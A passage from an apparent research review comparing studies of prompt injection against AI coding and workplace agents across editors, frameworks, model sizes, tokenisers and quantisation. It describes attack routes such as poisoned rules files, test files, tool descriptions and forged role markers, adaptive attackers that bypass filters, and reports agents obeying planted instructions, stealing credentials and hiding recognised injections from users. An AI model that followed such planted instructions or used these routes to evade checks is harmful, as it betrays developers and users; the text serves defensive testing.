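Marking also has to cover every route into the context. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested agents in simulated workplaces. On file-management tasks, GPT-5.4 carried out 59.3% of the attacks in tool descriptions but only 5.1% of those in files and other parts of the environment. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 92.6% and 7.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out none of the attacks in tool descriptions. The attacks differed between the two routes, so position may not explain the whole gap. Still, a harness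 that marked only files and tool results would have missed tool descriptions, where the GPT and Gemini agents were most vulnerable.

An input filter can be a simple rule, such as removing HTML comments, or a classifier that estimates whether a text contains an attack. A rule is predictable but covers only one hiding place. A classifier covers more, but even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long session. If it wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand and the agent reads 200 files, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Making the classifier less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

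An action classifier checks what the agent is about to do, so an attacker can't defeat it just by hiding the payload better. But it has to judge whether the user would want the action, and many harmful actions, such as installing a disguised package, look routine.

Approval prompts leave that judgement to the developer, who sees only the actions that the harness treats as risky. Liu and colleagues tested attacks that avoid the terminal. They changed their payloads so that the agent would write the commands into a source file, where they would run whenever someone ran the program. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the agent's code contained the malicious pattern. This figure doesn't measure how often developers would run the code without reading it. But a product that asks for approval of terminal commands and silently accepts file edits can delay an attack without stopping it.

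Allowlists have a similar gap. A developer who allows the test runner also allows any code in the test files to run, because the command's name stays the same when someone adds malicious code to a test.

Sandboxes and network limits can reduce the damage from an attack even if nobody recognises it, but they don't make the model less likely to follow hidden instructions. An agent without network access can't send a password file to an attacker, but it can still put a backdoor into the project it is editing, and the developer may then publish it.

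### The same models in Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Liu and colleagues tested all 314 AIShellJack payloads in one TypeScript project, using both Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Claude Sonnet 4 carried out 69.1% of the payloads in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out 41.1% in Copilot. For Gemini in Cursor, Liu and colleagues report 76.8% in the main results and 73.9% in their analysis of failures.

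| Outcome | Claude in Cursor | Claude in Copilot | Gemini in Cursor | Gemini in Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the attacker's command | 69.1% | 52.2% | 73.9% | 41.1% |
| Ran only ordinary commands | 8.0% | 21.3% | 11.5% | 44.9% |
| Ran no commands | 24.8% | 26.8% | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Began the attack but didn't finish | 1.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

The Gemini columns add up to 100%, apart from rounding, and this supports the lower figure for Cursor. The column for Claude in Cursor adds up to 103.8%, so at least one number there is wrong. Errors of this size are too small to explain the gaps between the editors, which are about 17 points for Claude and 33 to 36 for Gemini. With 314 payloads in each group, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 8 points.

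Approval prompts can't explain the gaps either, because the researchers turned on automatic approval in both editors. Nearly all the additional failed attacks in Copilot were sessions in which the agent ran commands for the user's task but not the attacker's. For Gemini, such sessions rose from 11.5% in Cursor to 44.9% in Copilot, an increase about as large as the drop in successful attacks. In one case, the payload was an instruction to overwrite the file that controls remote logins. Claude overwrote it in both editors. Gemini overwrote it in Cursor but only installed packages for the project in Copilot.

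The cause is therefore probably how each editor presents the payload or instructs the model. The rules files came from a collection written for Cursor, which treats such files as standing instructions. Copilot may have treated the same text as an ordinary document. The vendors' system prompts may also have differed in how strongly they told the model to follow project files. Liu and colleagues couldn't check either possibility, because they had no access to the editors' internal logs and their test recorded only commands and code.

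Copilot was safer than Cursor against some kinds of attack but not others. When the payload was an instruction to collect passwords stored in the operating system, Claude complied in nine of nine cases in Cursor and two of nine in Copilot, while Gemini complied in seven of nine in Cursor and one of nine in Copilot. When the payload was an instruction to collect login details left unprotected in files and similar places, Gemini complied slightly more often in Copilot (11 of 14 cases) than in Cursor (nine of 14).

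Which model looked more resistant also depended on the editor. In Cursor, Gemini was the more vulnerable of the two, though the gap could be chance if the lower figure is correct. In Copilot, Gemini was more resistant by 11 points. Someone who used the Cursor results to choose a model for Copilot would have chosen the more vulnerable one, at least for these payloads and these 2025 versions.

### The same models in different agent frameworks

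DTap seems at first to contradict this. Chen and colleagues (not the group behind Meta-SecAlign) gave agents tasks in 14 fields, using simulated copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal, and planted attacks in the material the agents would encounter. They ran some models in two frameworks, harnesses that developers can use to build their own agents. On legal work, changing the framework made almost no difference.

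| Type of work | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 9.5% | 12.5% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| File management | 1.2% | 3.1% | 44.3% | 20.0% |
| Coding | 15.3% | 29.3% | 79.3% | 65.3% |

The contradiction mostly disappears on coding tasks. Moving to OpenClaw raised the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 by 14 points, nearly doubling it, and lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 by 14 points. Those averages give equal weight to nine kinds of attack, although the percentages imply that one kind had only two tasks and another had 28. If all 165 tasks count equally, the move still raises the rate for Opus, from 18.2% to 32.1%, and lowers it for GPT-5.2, from 86.1% to 66.1%, so the smallest groups don't account for the differences.

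Chen and colleagues conclude from the GPT-5.2 results that OpenClaw is better at reducing risk in coding, but the Opus results suggest the opposite. Almost half of GPT-5.2's improvement in OpenClaw came from one kind of attack, which plants a dangerous shortcut in the command line's settings. That attack's success rate dropped from 84% to 24%. Opus never fell for it in either framework, so it could not improve on it, and it did worse in OpenClaw on seven of the other eight kinds.

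The way the researchers produced the attacks may also have made moving GPT-5.2 to OpenClaw look more protective than it is. An automated attacker revised each attack for up to ten rounds against a stand-in agent, such as GPT-5.1 in the Agents SDK, and the researchers then used the successful versions unchanged on every other agent. GPT-5.2 in the Agents SDK closely resembles that stand-in. In OpenClaw, some attacks may fail only because they were tailored to a different setup, and an attacker who refined them against OpenClaw might regain much of the lost success rate. Opus did not resemble the stand-in in either framework.

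The frameworks differ in ways that could affect security. Chen and colleagues often saw agents in the Agents SDK and in Google's framework carry out a harmful action and then refuse to do it. In one test where the user was the attacker, GPT-5.2 posted four fake restaurant reviews and then declined to help with deceptive reviews. The researchers suspect that these frameworks lead models to request several actions at once, without pausing to consider the consequences of each. Claude Code and OpenClaw make the model act one step at a time. This explanation fits GPT-5.2's better results in OpenClaw, but nobody has tested it by changing only whether the model requests actions together or one at a time.

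Chen and colleagues say that harness design was the main influence on robustness for most of the agents they tested. They point out that replacing the Agents SDK with OpenClaw cut GPT-5.2's overall success rate for indirect attacks from 46.7% to 35.6%, whereas replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 in the Agents SDK cut it by only 6.7 points. But replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw had a larger effect than the change of harness, cutting the overall rate from 35.6% to 17.7%. On coding tasks in OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 carried out 65.3% of the attacks, Opus 4.6 29.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 9.5% and GPT-5.5 7.9%. Changing the model could therefore matter about four times as much as changing the harness did for GPT-5.2 or Opus.

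A comparison of how agents resist attacks through tool descriptions has a similar problem, because the agents were running different models. Chen and colleagues credit OpenClaw with stronger protection because its rate was 21.1% with GPT-5.5, against 63.4% for Google's framework with Gemini 3 Pro. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenClaw's rate was 63.8%.

After the move to OpenClaw, GPT-5.2's average completion rate for harmless tasks fell only from 80.5% to 78.5%, but the change varied by type of task. On office workflows, attack success fell from 63.1% to 26.1%, but task completion also fell, from 76.4% to 61.0%, so some of the apparent gain in security may come from the model being less able to do the tasks. On coding tasks, completion fell by only 2.5 points, too little to explain the 14-point drop in attack success.

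Frameworks may have mattered less in DTap's legal tasks than editors did in AIShellJack because every DTap agent reached its simulated services through the same kind of tool interface, and many of the legal attacks arrived through it in case notes and documents. Cursor and Copilot each have their own tools and their own way of loading project files, so how the same payload reaches the model can vary more between them. Opus also carried out so few of the legal attacks that no framework could have lowered its rate by 17 points, let alone 33.

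### What the user asks for and what the user supplies

A developer also shapes the model's surroundings by choosing what to delegate. The earlier figures from *Beyond the Payload* covered only the basic wording of each request. The full test, CIPR, kept the attacks fixed while varying the task, its phrasing and the instructions supplied to the agent. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, worked on 20 real code projects and received four tasks in four phrasings with three sets of supplied instructions. Each of the 48 combinations ran 40 times, for 1,920 runs in total. An attack counted as successful only if data from the machine reached a server that stood in for the attacker's.

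| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |

Attacks again succeeded most often during test runs, at more than five times the rate for bug fixes. The payload was in a configuration file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three. It was working code rather than a sentence addressed to the agent, so it could run without the model treating it as an instruction.

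The model didn't even have to read it. Among the runs without supplied instructions, the published percentages imply these counts:

| Task | Succeeded after the agent read the file | Succeeded although it hadn't |
|---|---|---|
| Install and build the project | 37 of 140 (26%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| Run the tests | 59 of 115 (51%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

In the installation task, reading the configuration file seems to have protected the user, although 22 runs are too few for a firm conclusion. The agent often recognised a suspicious command in the file and avoided it. When it ran the tests, it more often treated the poisoned file as a normal part of the test setup. In one matched pair of runs on the JavaScript library axios, the agent noticed the malicious command during installation and warned the user. When asked to get the tests to pass, it read the poisoned test file, ran the tests again and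 gave no warning.

The user's request had made little difference in the test by Liu and colleagues, where the same 20 payloads succeeded 15 to 19 times. The standard request to refactor the code produced the lowest figure, and even asking for a rewritten README led to 18 successes. (The paper's text gives the range as 17 to 19, but its table includes the 15.)

The two results are compatible because the payloads reached the agent in different ways. A rules file applies to every task, and the payloads in it were instructions to act before doing any other work. A poisoned test file has no effect until someone runs the tests. The user's choice of task should therefore matter much less for an attack in a rules file than for one in code that runs only in some tasks.

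The tests also differed in how small an effect they could detect. In CIPR, attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs with the standard phrasing, 21.1% with a chatty, vague phrasing, 20.5% with a very short one, and 26.5% with one full of typos. Liu and colleagues used 20 payloads, so a difference of 5 points would be a single success, and 18 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%.

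The evidence that phrasing matters is weak even in CIPR. The overall test gave a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers chose the three unusual phrasings from a list of 15 because they differed most from the standard one in a pilot on part of the same material. The differences ranged from −10.6 to +7.3 points in the pilot, but only from −5.3 to +0.7 in the full experiment. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers select the most extreme results from a small trial.

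The short phrasing may have helped only because the agent did less. In one project, the standard request led to 52 tool commands, including six test runs, one of which set off the payload. The short request led to 37 commands and two test runs, neither of which reached the payload. The paper also suggests that a vague request makes the agent explore more and discover the poisoned file, but in this example the agent ran fewer commands after the short request. The payload would still be there if the developer later ran the full tests.

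### Whether security rules help

CIPR also tested written security rules, a common safeguard. In one condition, the agent received ordinary skill files collected from GitHub. In another, it received the same kind of files plus rules that, for example, banned running unverified code and required the agent to ask before making network requests.

| Supplied to the agent | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
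|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.6% | 10.5% |
| Skills | 25.5% | 10.1% |
| Skills and security rules | 22.3% | 14.8% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because only the rules differ. Warnings became more common, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Successful attacks fell by about 3 percentage points, but that could easily be random variation, since with about 640 runs in each group the true effect could be anything from a slight increase to a reduction of about 8 points. According to *Beyond the Payload*, the warning often came after the payload had already run. A harness that paused the agent as soon as it raised a concern would make earlier warnings more useful, but it couldn't undo a command that had finished.

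The rules may have worked better where the agent was already inspecting files. In the installation task, the share of runs with warnings rose from 31% to 43% when the rules were added, and the share with successful attacks fell from 26% to 19%. In the bug-fixing task, attacks succeeded slightly more often with the rules. Each figure comes from about 160 runs, so the difference between tasks could also be due to chance.

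Adding the security rules to the skills did not clearly change how often the agent completed its tasks. The paper gives two sets of completion figures that don't agree, but the change is small in both, from 55.8% to 57.2% in one and from 35.2% to 34.8% in the other. Giving the agent skills did lower completion, by 8.5 points in the first set. Comparing an agent with no extra files to one with both skills and rules would therefore make the rules appear responsible for a loss that came with the skills.

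The choice of product affected attack success more than the rules did. Across all tasks and phrasings, with no rules supplied, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 22.6% of runs in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode. OpenCode warned the user in only 6.0% of runs, against 10.5% for Codex, so better detection doesn't explain its lower attack success rate. It also completed fewer tasks, 20.6% against 36.8%, so part of the difference may come from running less code. However, the completion figures are doubtful because the same table lists no completed tasks for Claude Code in 610 runs.

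The researchers let all these agents act without asking for approval, so the tests measured how the products guide a model, not how well approval prompts protect a developer who reads them. Blocking all outgoing connections would have reduced the measured success rate to zero in every product, even if the agents had run the same code.

### Safeguards against attackers who adapt

AIShellJack and CIPR did not adapt their payloads to each defence, so a safeguard that scored well against them might still fail against an attacker who does. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

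DTap's automated attacker adapts by finding which step stopped an attack and concentrating on that step. After each failure, a second program reads the agent's record and reports what went wrong. The attacker then moves the payload if the agent never saw it, or rewords it if the agent saw it and refused. The attacker also stores what worked on similar goals.

Improving the attacks can greatly raise a near-zero success rate. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw plainly worded malicious coding requests, it carried out 0.6% of them. After the automated attacker improved the requests, it carried out 32.9%. In the Agents SDK, the same model's rate rose from 27.5% to 62.5%. On file-management tasks, six combinations of model and framework refused every plain request but carried out between 22.6% and 84.0% of the improved ones. The malicious requests came from the user, so these tests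 measure resistance to misuse rather than to hidden instructions. The attacks were developed against a stand-in, and developing them directly against each agent would probably have raised the rates further.

Adding a second safeguard helps less than it seems to if both miss the same attacks. The chance that an attack gets past a text filter and a check on actions is

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(check misses, given that the filter missed)

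Suppose a filter and a check each miss 10% of a fixed set of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of the attacks get past both, but if the check misses half of the attacks that the filter missed, 5% do. An adaptive attacker looks for these shared mistakes, and two classifiers trained on similar examples are likely to have many of them. A filter and a network limit share fewer, because rewording an attack can't open a connection that the limit blocks.

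For this reason, some researchers prefer designs that restrict what outside text can influence, whether or not anyone recognises it as an attack. *Beyond the Payload* points to CaMeL and FIDES, which constrain the order of an agent's actions, and to PFI, which processes untrusted content in isolation. Checking every action thoroughly would slow the agent down, so the paper suggests a light check for routine edits and a stricter one for configuration and test files before they run.

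An attacker can also adapt to these limits by choosing a goal they permit. If the agent can't send data out, the attacker can tell it to add a vulnerability to the code instead. To compare two products fairly, a tester would have to let the attacker practise on each one separately and count every kind of harm still possible in it, not only the kind the safeguard was built to prevent.

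## Tests of open-weight and smaller models

Developers can build agents on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that write compliance documents and found that attacks succeeded more often on three open-weight models than on two commercial ones. The success rates were 89.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and 83.8% on Mistral-7B, compared with 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. The open-weight models are also much smaller, and their developers probably trained them less against attacks, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

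### Published weights, small size and light safety training

These properties often occur together, but any of them can occur alone. GPT-4o mini is small but has closed weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has open weights but is large. SecAlign 70B has open weights, but Meta trained it specifically to resist injection.

Closed models can be as vulnerable as open ones. In Gray Swan's competition, attackers succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on every model, 51% worked on Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier and 53% on the open-weight Qwen3 VL. The open-weight models were still generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT models, and attackers succeeded against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario where it was tested. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than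 leading American ones.

An open-weight model's resistance to attacks can vary with the type of work. In DTap's simulated workplaces, DeepSeek-V4-Pro carried out far fewer coding attacks than GPT-5.2 in the same harness. But on legal work, DeepSeek-V4-Pro carried out 76.6% of the attacks, the highest rate among the eight combinations of model and harness that Chen and colleagues tested.

Publishing a model's weights helps attackers, though it doesn't in itself make the model more likely to follow hidden instructions. They can test payloads on their own copy for as long as they like and optimise them using the parameters. Researchers who optimised payloads this way succeeded nearly half the time against Meta's specially trained model. Publication also leaves the choice of safeguards to whoever runs the model.

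### The two effects of low capability

A less capable model may be worse at recognising an attack, but the attack may still fail because the model never reaches the file with the payload, or tries to follow the instruction and can't.

GPT-4o mini resisted 30 of the 35 payloads in CodeIPI, as many as the larger GPT-4o, but it never pointed out an attack. According to Inspect Evals, it completed only 20 of the 45 bug fixes. It fixed the bug without obeying a payload in 18 runs, some of which may have contained no payload, so it must have failed to fix the bug in at least 12 of the 30 cases counted as resistance. In some of those cases, it may have resisted only because it did very little.

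In DTap, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b carried out 28.5% of the indirect attacks, compared with 46.7% for GPT-5.2 in the same harness, but it completed only 36.2% of the harmless tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that it complied with most attacks but often failed to finish them.

The results for different kinds of attack suggest that gpt-oss-120b also missed some payloads. Attacks placed only in tool descriptions succeeded 56.2% of the time on gpt-oss-120b and 50.1% on GPT-5.2. When attacks combined a tool description with text planted in the agent's surroundings, the rates were 21.7% and 65.6%, respectively. The harness gives the model its tool descriptions at the start, but the agent has to come across planted text while it works, and may miss it by stopping early or opening the wrong file.

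Low capability does not reliably prevent a model from carrying out attacks, because the attacker's task can be easier than the user's. On legal work, gpt-oss-120b completed 9.7% of the harmless tasks and 30.9% of the attacks. In finance, the figures were 12.8% and 33.6%.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to commercial models such as GPT-5.4. Each model worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, with one shell command per turn, on tasks such as debugging and deploying software. Attack success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, but no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. When an attack failed, the model had usually missed the payload, ignored it or failed to carry it out.

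Models that took more steps on the same tasks when no attack was present tended to be more vulnerable to attacks, with a correlation of about 0.5. One explanation is that a persistent agent reads more files and has more chances to act on what they contain. But within any one model, the number of steps a task took was unrelated to the success of attacks on it. The number of steps may therefore partly reflect some other difference between the models.

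A tester can estimate how much of a low rate comes from lack of skill by having the user ask for the same action openly. If the agent completes the action in a share c of those runs, and the attack succeeds in a share a of runs, then

share of runs in which the agent obeys ≈ a / c

Two agents can have the same 15% attack success rate but differ in how often they obey the attacks. An agent that can perform the action in 30% of runs when the user asks would obey about half of the attacks, while one that can do so in 90% of runs would obey about a sixth. This estimate assumes that the agent is equally able to perform the action whether the user or the attacker asks, and that it doesn't refuse the user. It also counts attacks the agent never read as disobeyed, so the tester should record which files the agent opened.

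### Whether larger models resist better

In Fisher's tests, Gemma 3 4B resisted all 90 injections and answered the user's question every time, so incompetence doesn't explain its resistance. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, followed 80 of the 90. The results below cover several open-weight models and include how often they issued a fraudulent refund in Fisher's customer-support test.

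| Model | Parameters | Injections obeyed | Refunds issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 0 of 90 | |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 80 of 90 | 4 of 9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 30 of 32 | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 80 of 90 | 5 of 9 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 75 of 90 | 5 of 9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Largest of the family | 31 of 90 | 4 of 9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 80 of 90 | 2 of 9 |

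(Empty cells are models for which Fisher gives no refund figure.)

Nvidia's larger Nemotron 3 models were more resistant. The small improvement from Nano to Super could be chance, but the drop to 34% for Ultra is far too large to be. Fisher thinks developers harden their flagship models more. This is plausible, but nobody has compared Nemotron models that differ only in size. The two gpt-oss models gave identical results, so close to the maximum that a real difference between them might not show. Fisher found no common pattern among the commercial developers either. Anthropic's cheapest model was its most resistant, while OpenAI's cheaper models were its least resistant.

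Mistral Large 3 obeyed most instructions to print a phrase but issued only two refunds in nine attempts, fewer than the much more resistant Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nine attempts are too few to rank the models, but the difference is a reason not to treat the 90-trial totals as a general measure of security. Many of those trials also used forged role markers in six formats, so a model's total depends partly on how it treats each format.

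A model's "size" can also mean either its total or its active parameter count. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many blocks called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. The total count includes every expert and determines how much memory the model needs. The active count includes only the parameters used for a given token and determines how much computation that token takes. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. Mistral Large 3 has about 41 billion active parameters, so it is 168 times the size of Gemma 3 4B by total count but only about ten times by active count.

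*Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on notices that warn pilots of hazards. Attack success rates ranged only from 52.9% to 63.9%, and the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the highest. The paper concludes that parameter count doesn't predict susceptibility among these models. Its size column mixes active and total parameter counts, listing Llama 4 Scout by its 17 billion active parameters but gpt-oss-120b by its total, of which only about 5 billion are active per token. Ranking all the models by either measure still shows no trend. With about 140 attempts per model, each rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest effect of size.

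Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences between developers. The University of Illinois's *SecFid*, a test of defences against injection, gives Qwen 2.5 a security score of 67.8% at 7 billion parameters, 49.8% at 14 billion and 66.0% at 32 billion. Nguyen and colleagues found a weak correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. That is close to the −0.31 that Dziemian and colleagues found with a different capability test, and with 19 models it could easily be chance.

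*Systematically Analyzing Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in Diverse LLM Architectures* (Benjamin, Braca and colleagues, 2024) is the main source for the opposite view. It reported a strong correlation between parameter count and vulnerability across 36 models. In October 2024, the researchers gave each model four prompts asking for code for a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. The models complied in 56% of the 144 tests. The requests came directly from the user, so the tests measured jailbreaking rather than indirect injection, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters.

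The study is poor evidence for an effect of model size on vulnerability in either direction. Its regression, which predicted whether a model would be vulnerable to at least one prompt, gave size a coefficient of −0.34, suggesting that larger models were slightly less vulnerable. The regression was right 86% of the time, but 31 of the 36 models were vulnerable to at least one prompt, so always predicting "vulnerable" would have been just as accurate.

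### What training and reasoning added in the competition

Attackers in the competition beat SecAlign 70B in most of the 29 scenarios it faced, even though its training might be expected to matter more than its size. In SecFid, the same training method raised the security score of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.8% to 99.3%. A faulty installation is an unlikely explanation for the competition result, because Meta advised the organisers on how to host the model.

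The more likely reason is that the competition's attackers could adapt. Successful attacks on SecAlign 70B and several other models became more frequent somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective strategy and begun to reuse it.

Reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2, which resisted the transferred attacks slightly better with it than without. With 2,449 attacks per version, the five-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce. The test was also biased against the reasoning version, since 211 of the attacks were included because they had beaten it. But the developer, Moonshot, released the two versions as separate sets of weights, so differences in training could explain some or all of the gap.

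### Recognising an injection and obeying it anyway

The large Qwen model in Fisher's tests was Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. It often recognised the injections but still obeyed them, sometimes because it concluded that the tester wanted the phrase, and it never told the user about them. When Fisher pasted the same exchange into a terminal by hand, the model concluded that the test called for a refusal, and refused.

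A benchmark score for such a model partly measures how it guesses what the tester wants. Let s be the share of attempts in which the model suspects a test, r its rate of obedience when it doesn't, and g its rate of obedience when it does. Then

measured rate = (1 − s) × r + s × g

Suppose two models each obey 20% of the injections they think are real, and each suspects a test 60% of the time. If the first usually guesses that the tester wants obedience (g = 80%) and the second usually guesses that the tester wants a refusal (g = 5%), their measured rates are 56% and 11%, though they might be equally vulnerable in real use. A tester can't correct for this without knowing how often each model suspected a test, and a model's written reasoning may not show every suspicion.

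Fisher recommends payloads with a believable goal and no obvious test phrase. His refund test came closer to that, and Qwen3.5 still issued the refund in four of nine attempts. Its guesses about the tester therefore probably don't explain all of its obedience. A model can also recognize an injection without obeying it. MiniMax M3 noticed the injection in 81 of 87 trials, told the user in 32 and obeyed in five.

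Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Readable Before Actionable* that a probe could tell whether Qwen-2.5-7B was processing a command as an instruction or as data. Altering the model's activations along the direction that separates the two never changed its choice of tool when done in layers 8 to 16, but the same kind of alteration in layers 18 to 22 changed 82% to 98% of choices. A model can therefore represent the difference between instructions and data in layers where that difference has little effect on what it does.

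### The same weights on different hosts

Two companies can run the same model and get different results because each chooses its own software and settings for running it. These include the chat template, which turns a list of messages into a single sequence with role markers. *ChatInject* (2025) placed payloads inside imitation templates and found that they worked better the more closely the templates resembled the target model's. The gpt-oss model was comparatively resistant to payloads in other models' templates.

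The host's tokeniser also matters, because it determines whether a forged marker becomes a genuine reserved token. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by keeping the weights and injected text the same and changing only how the tokeniser encoded the forged markers. Splitting a marker into ordinary word fragments makes the input longer, so they added tokens elsewhere in the reserved-token version to match the length. Each model faced 400 simulated cases, and an attack counted as successful if the model called the harmful tool the attacker had named.

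| Model | Forged markers become reserved tokens | Forged markers become ordinary fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% |

One tokeniser setting lowered the attack's success rate by nearly 60 points on three of the models and changed how they ranked by vulnerability. Llama was more vulnerable than Qwen when the markers became reserved tokens, but far less vulnerable when they became ordinary fragments. A comparison of the two models on a single host would have shown only one of these rankings.

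Qwen3-8B seems to infer from the text alone that a new turn has begun. When the researchers switched off its reasoning, the attack with ordinary fragments succeeded only 35.8% of the time. Reasoning therefore made Qwen3-8B more vulnerable to this attack, whereas the reasoning version of Kimi K2 was more resistant than the non-reasoning version. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money could make an agent safer or less safe, depending on the model and the attack.

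A host can easily use the less safe tokeniser setting without knowing it. The popular serving program vLLM lets text in a tool result become reserved tokens. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, provides an option that prevents this, but only for markers that the model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues examined the site's 400 most-downloaded chat models and found that, for 255 of them, the option does not cover some of the markers around tool calls and tool output. Forging only those markers still gave attackers an advantage of 9 to 20 points.

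The effect was smaller in full agent tasks, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. The safer setting also does not stop a persistent attacker. By searching for alternative spellings of the markers, the researchers raised the attack success rate to within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the rate without that setting.

Another common difference is quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. The model then needs less memory but loses some accuracy. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B at 16 bits with three compressed versions, using 300 prompts per test. AWQ is a compression method designed to protect the most important parameters.

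| Version of Qwen3-4B | Fulfilled harmful requests | Complied with deceptive requests | Followed ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14.7% | 42.7% | 83.3% |
| 8-bit | 13.3% | 47.0% | 80.3% |
| AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% | 77.7% |
| 4-bit | 19.0% | 53.7% | 82.3% |

The 4-bit version followed ordinary instructions almost as well as the original but complied with deceptive requests 11 percentage points more often. An operator who tested only ordinary instructions would have missed the change. The 4-bit version also fulfilled more harmful requests, but that increase is small enough to be chance. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit compression raised the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 56.7% to 77.6%, but 42% of the answers were largely repetition, and the model's score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. As a coding agent, the compressed model might carry out fewer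 attacks because it can no longer do much.

These tests measure how a model treats requests from its user, so they don't show how quantisation affects indirect injection. The researchers also looked for text that would make the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B comply while the original refused. On prompts not used in the search, the text they found widened the gap in harmful compliance between the two versions from 8.2 to 13.6 points. The effect was modest, but attackers can target the quantised version of a model, and testing only the original weights could miss such an attack.

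Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken a model's security. SecAlign training raised Llama 3.3 70B's security score to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity, which SecFid uses to measure a defence's side effects, from 96.5% to 71.0%. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier findings that fine-tuning on benign examples can weaken a model's refusals, and that the choice of examples matters. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code therefore can't assume that the model will keep its original protection, although those findings concern harmful requests rather than hidden instructions.

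Defensive instructions in system prompts have had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added them in a set of cases where attacks worked unusually well, and the average success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models also became less able to do the user's work. In Fisher's tests of open-weight models, a one-line reminder of the kind that agent frameworks use did not reduce compliance, which was 97% before and 99% after. A five-clause policy reduced it only to about half. The two tests used different models and attacks, so they don't show which wording works best, but they suggest that the mere presence of a warning is a poor guide to how much protection it gives.

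Hosts may also add filters that the downloaded weights don't include. When Nguyen and colleagues used separate safety classifiers, attacks still succeeded about 44% of the time on the same difficult cases. The classifiers were built for chat and worked poorly on instructions planted in files and other parts of a project.

Context limits are less well studied. To save memory, a host may set a shorter limit than the model supports, which makes a payload or a safety rule more likely to drop out of the context before the agent acts. To test this effect, an experiment would have to keep the sessions the same and change only the limit.

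### What an operator would have to test

A model's published score can help an operator choose what to try, but the operator has to test the copy that will actually run, with the same weights, quantisation, template, tokeniser settings, system prompt, context limit, reasoning setting and filters. The operator can find some problems without running an attack, for example by passing text that resembles role markers through the tool channel and checking whether the tokeniser produces reserved tokens.

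Tests should include harmless tasks as well as attacks, and the logs should record whether the agent opened the file containing the hidden instructions, began to follow them and finished. Having the user openly request the same action helps show whether the agent resisted the attack or was unable to carry it out. If two copies of a model give different results, changing one setting at a time can show which setting is responsible.

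A small number of attempts cannot rule out a low success rate. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. All 90 attempts against Gemma 3 4B failed, which is still compatible with a success rate of about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300 attempts, if all of them failed. The attempts should also vary, because running one payload 300 times reveals little about any other.

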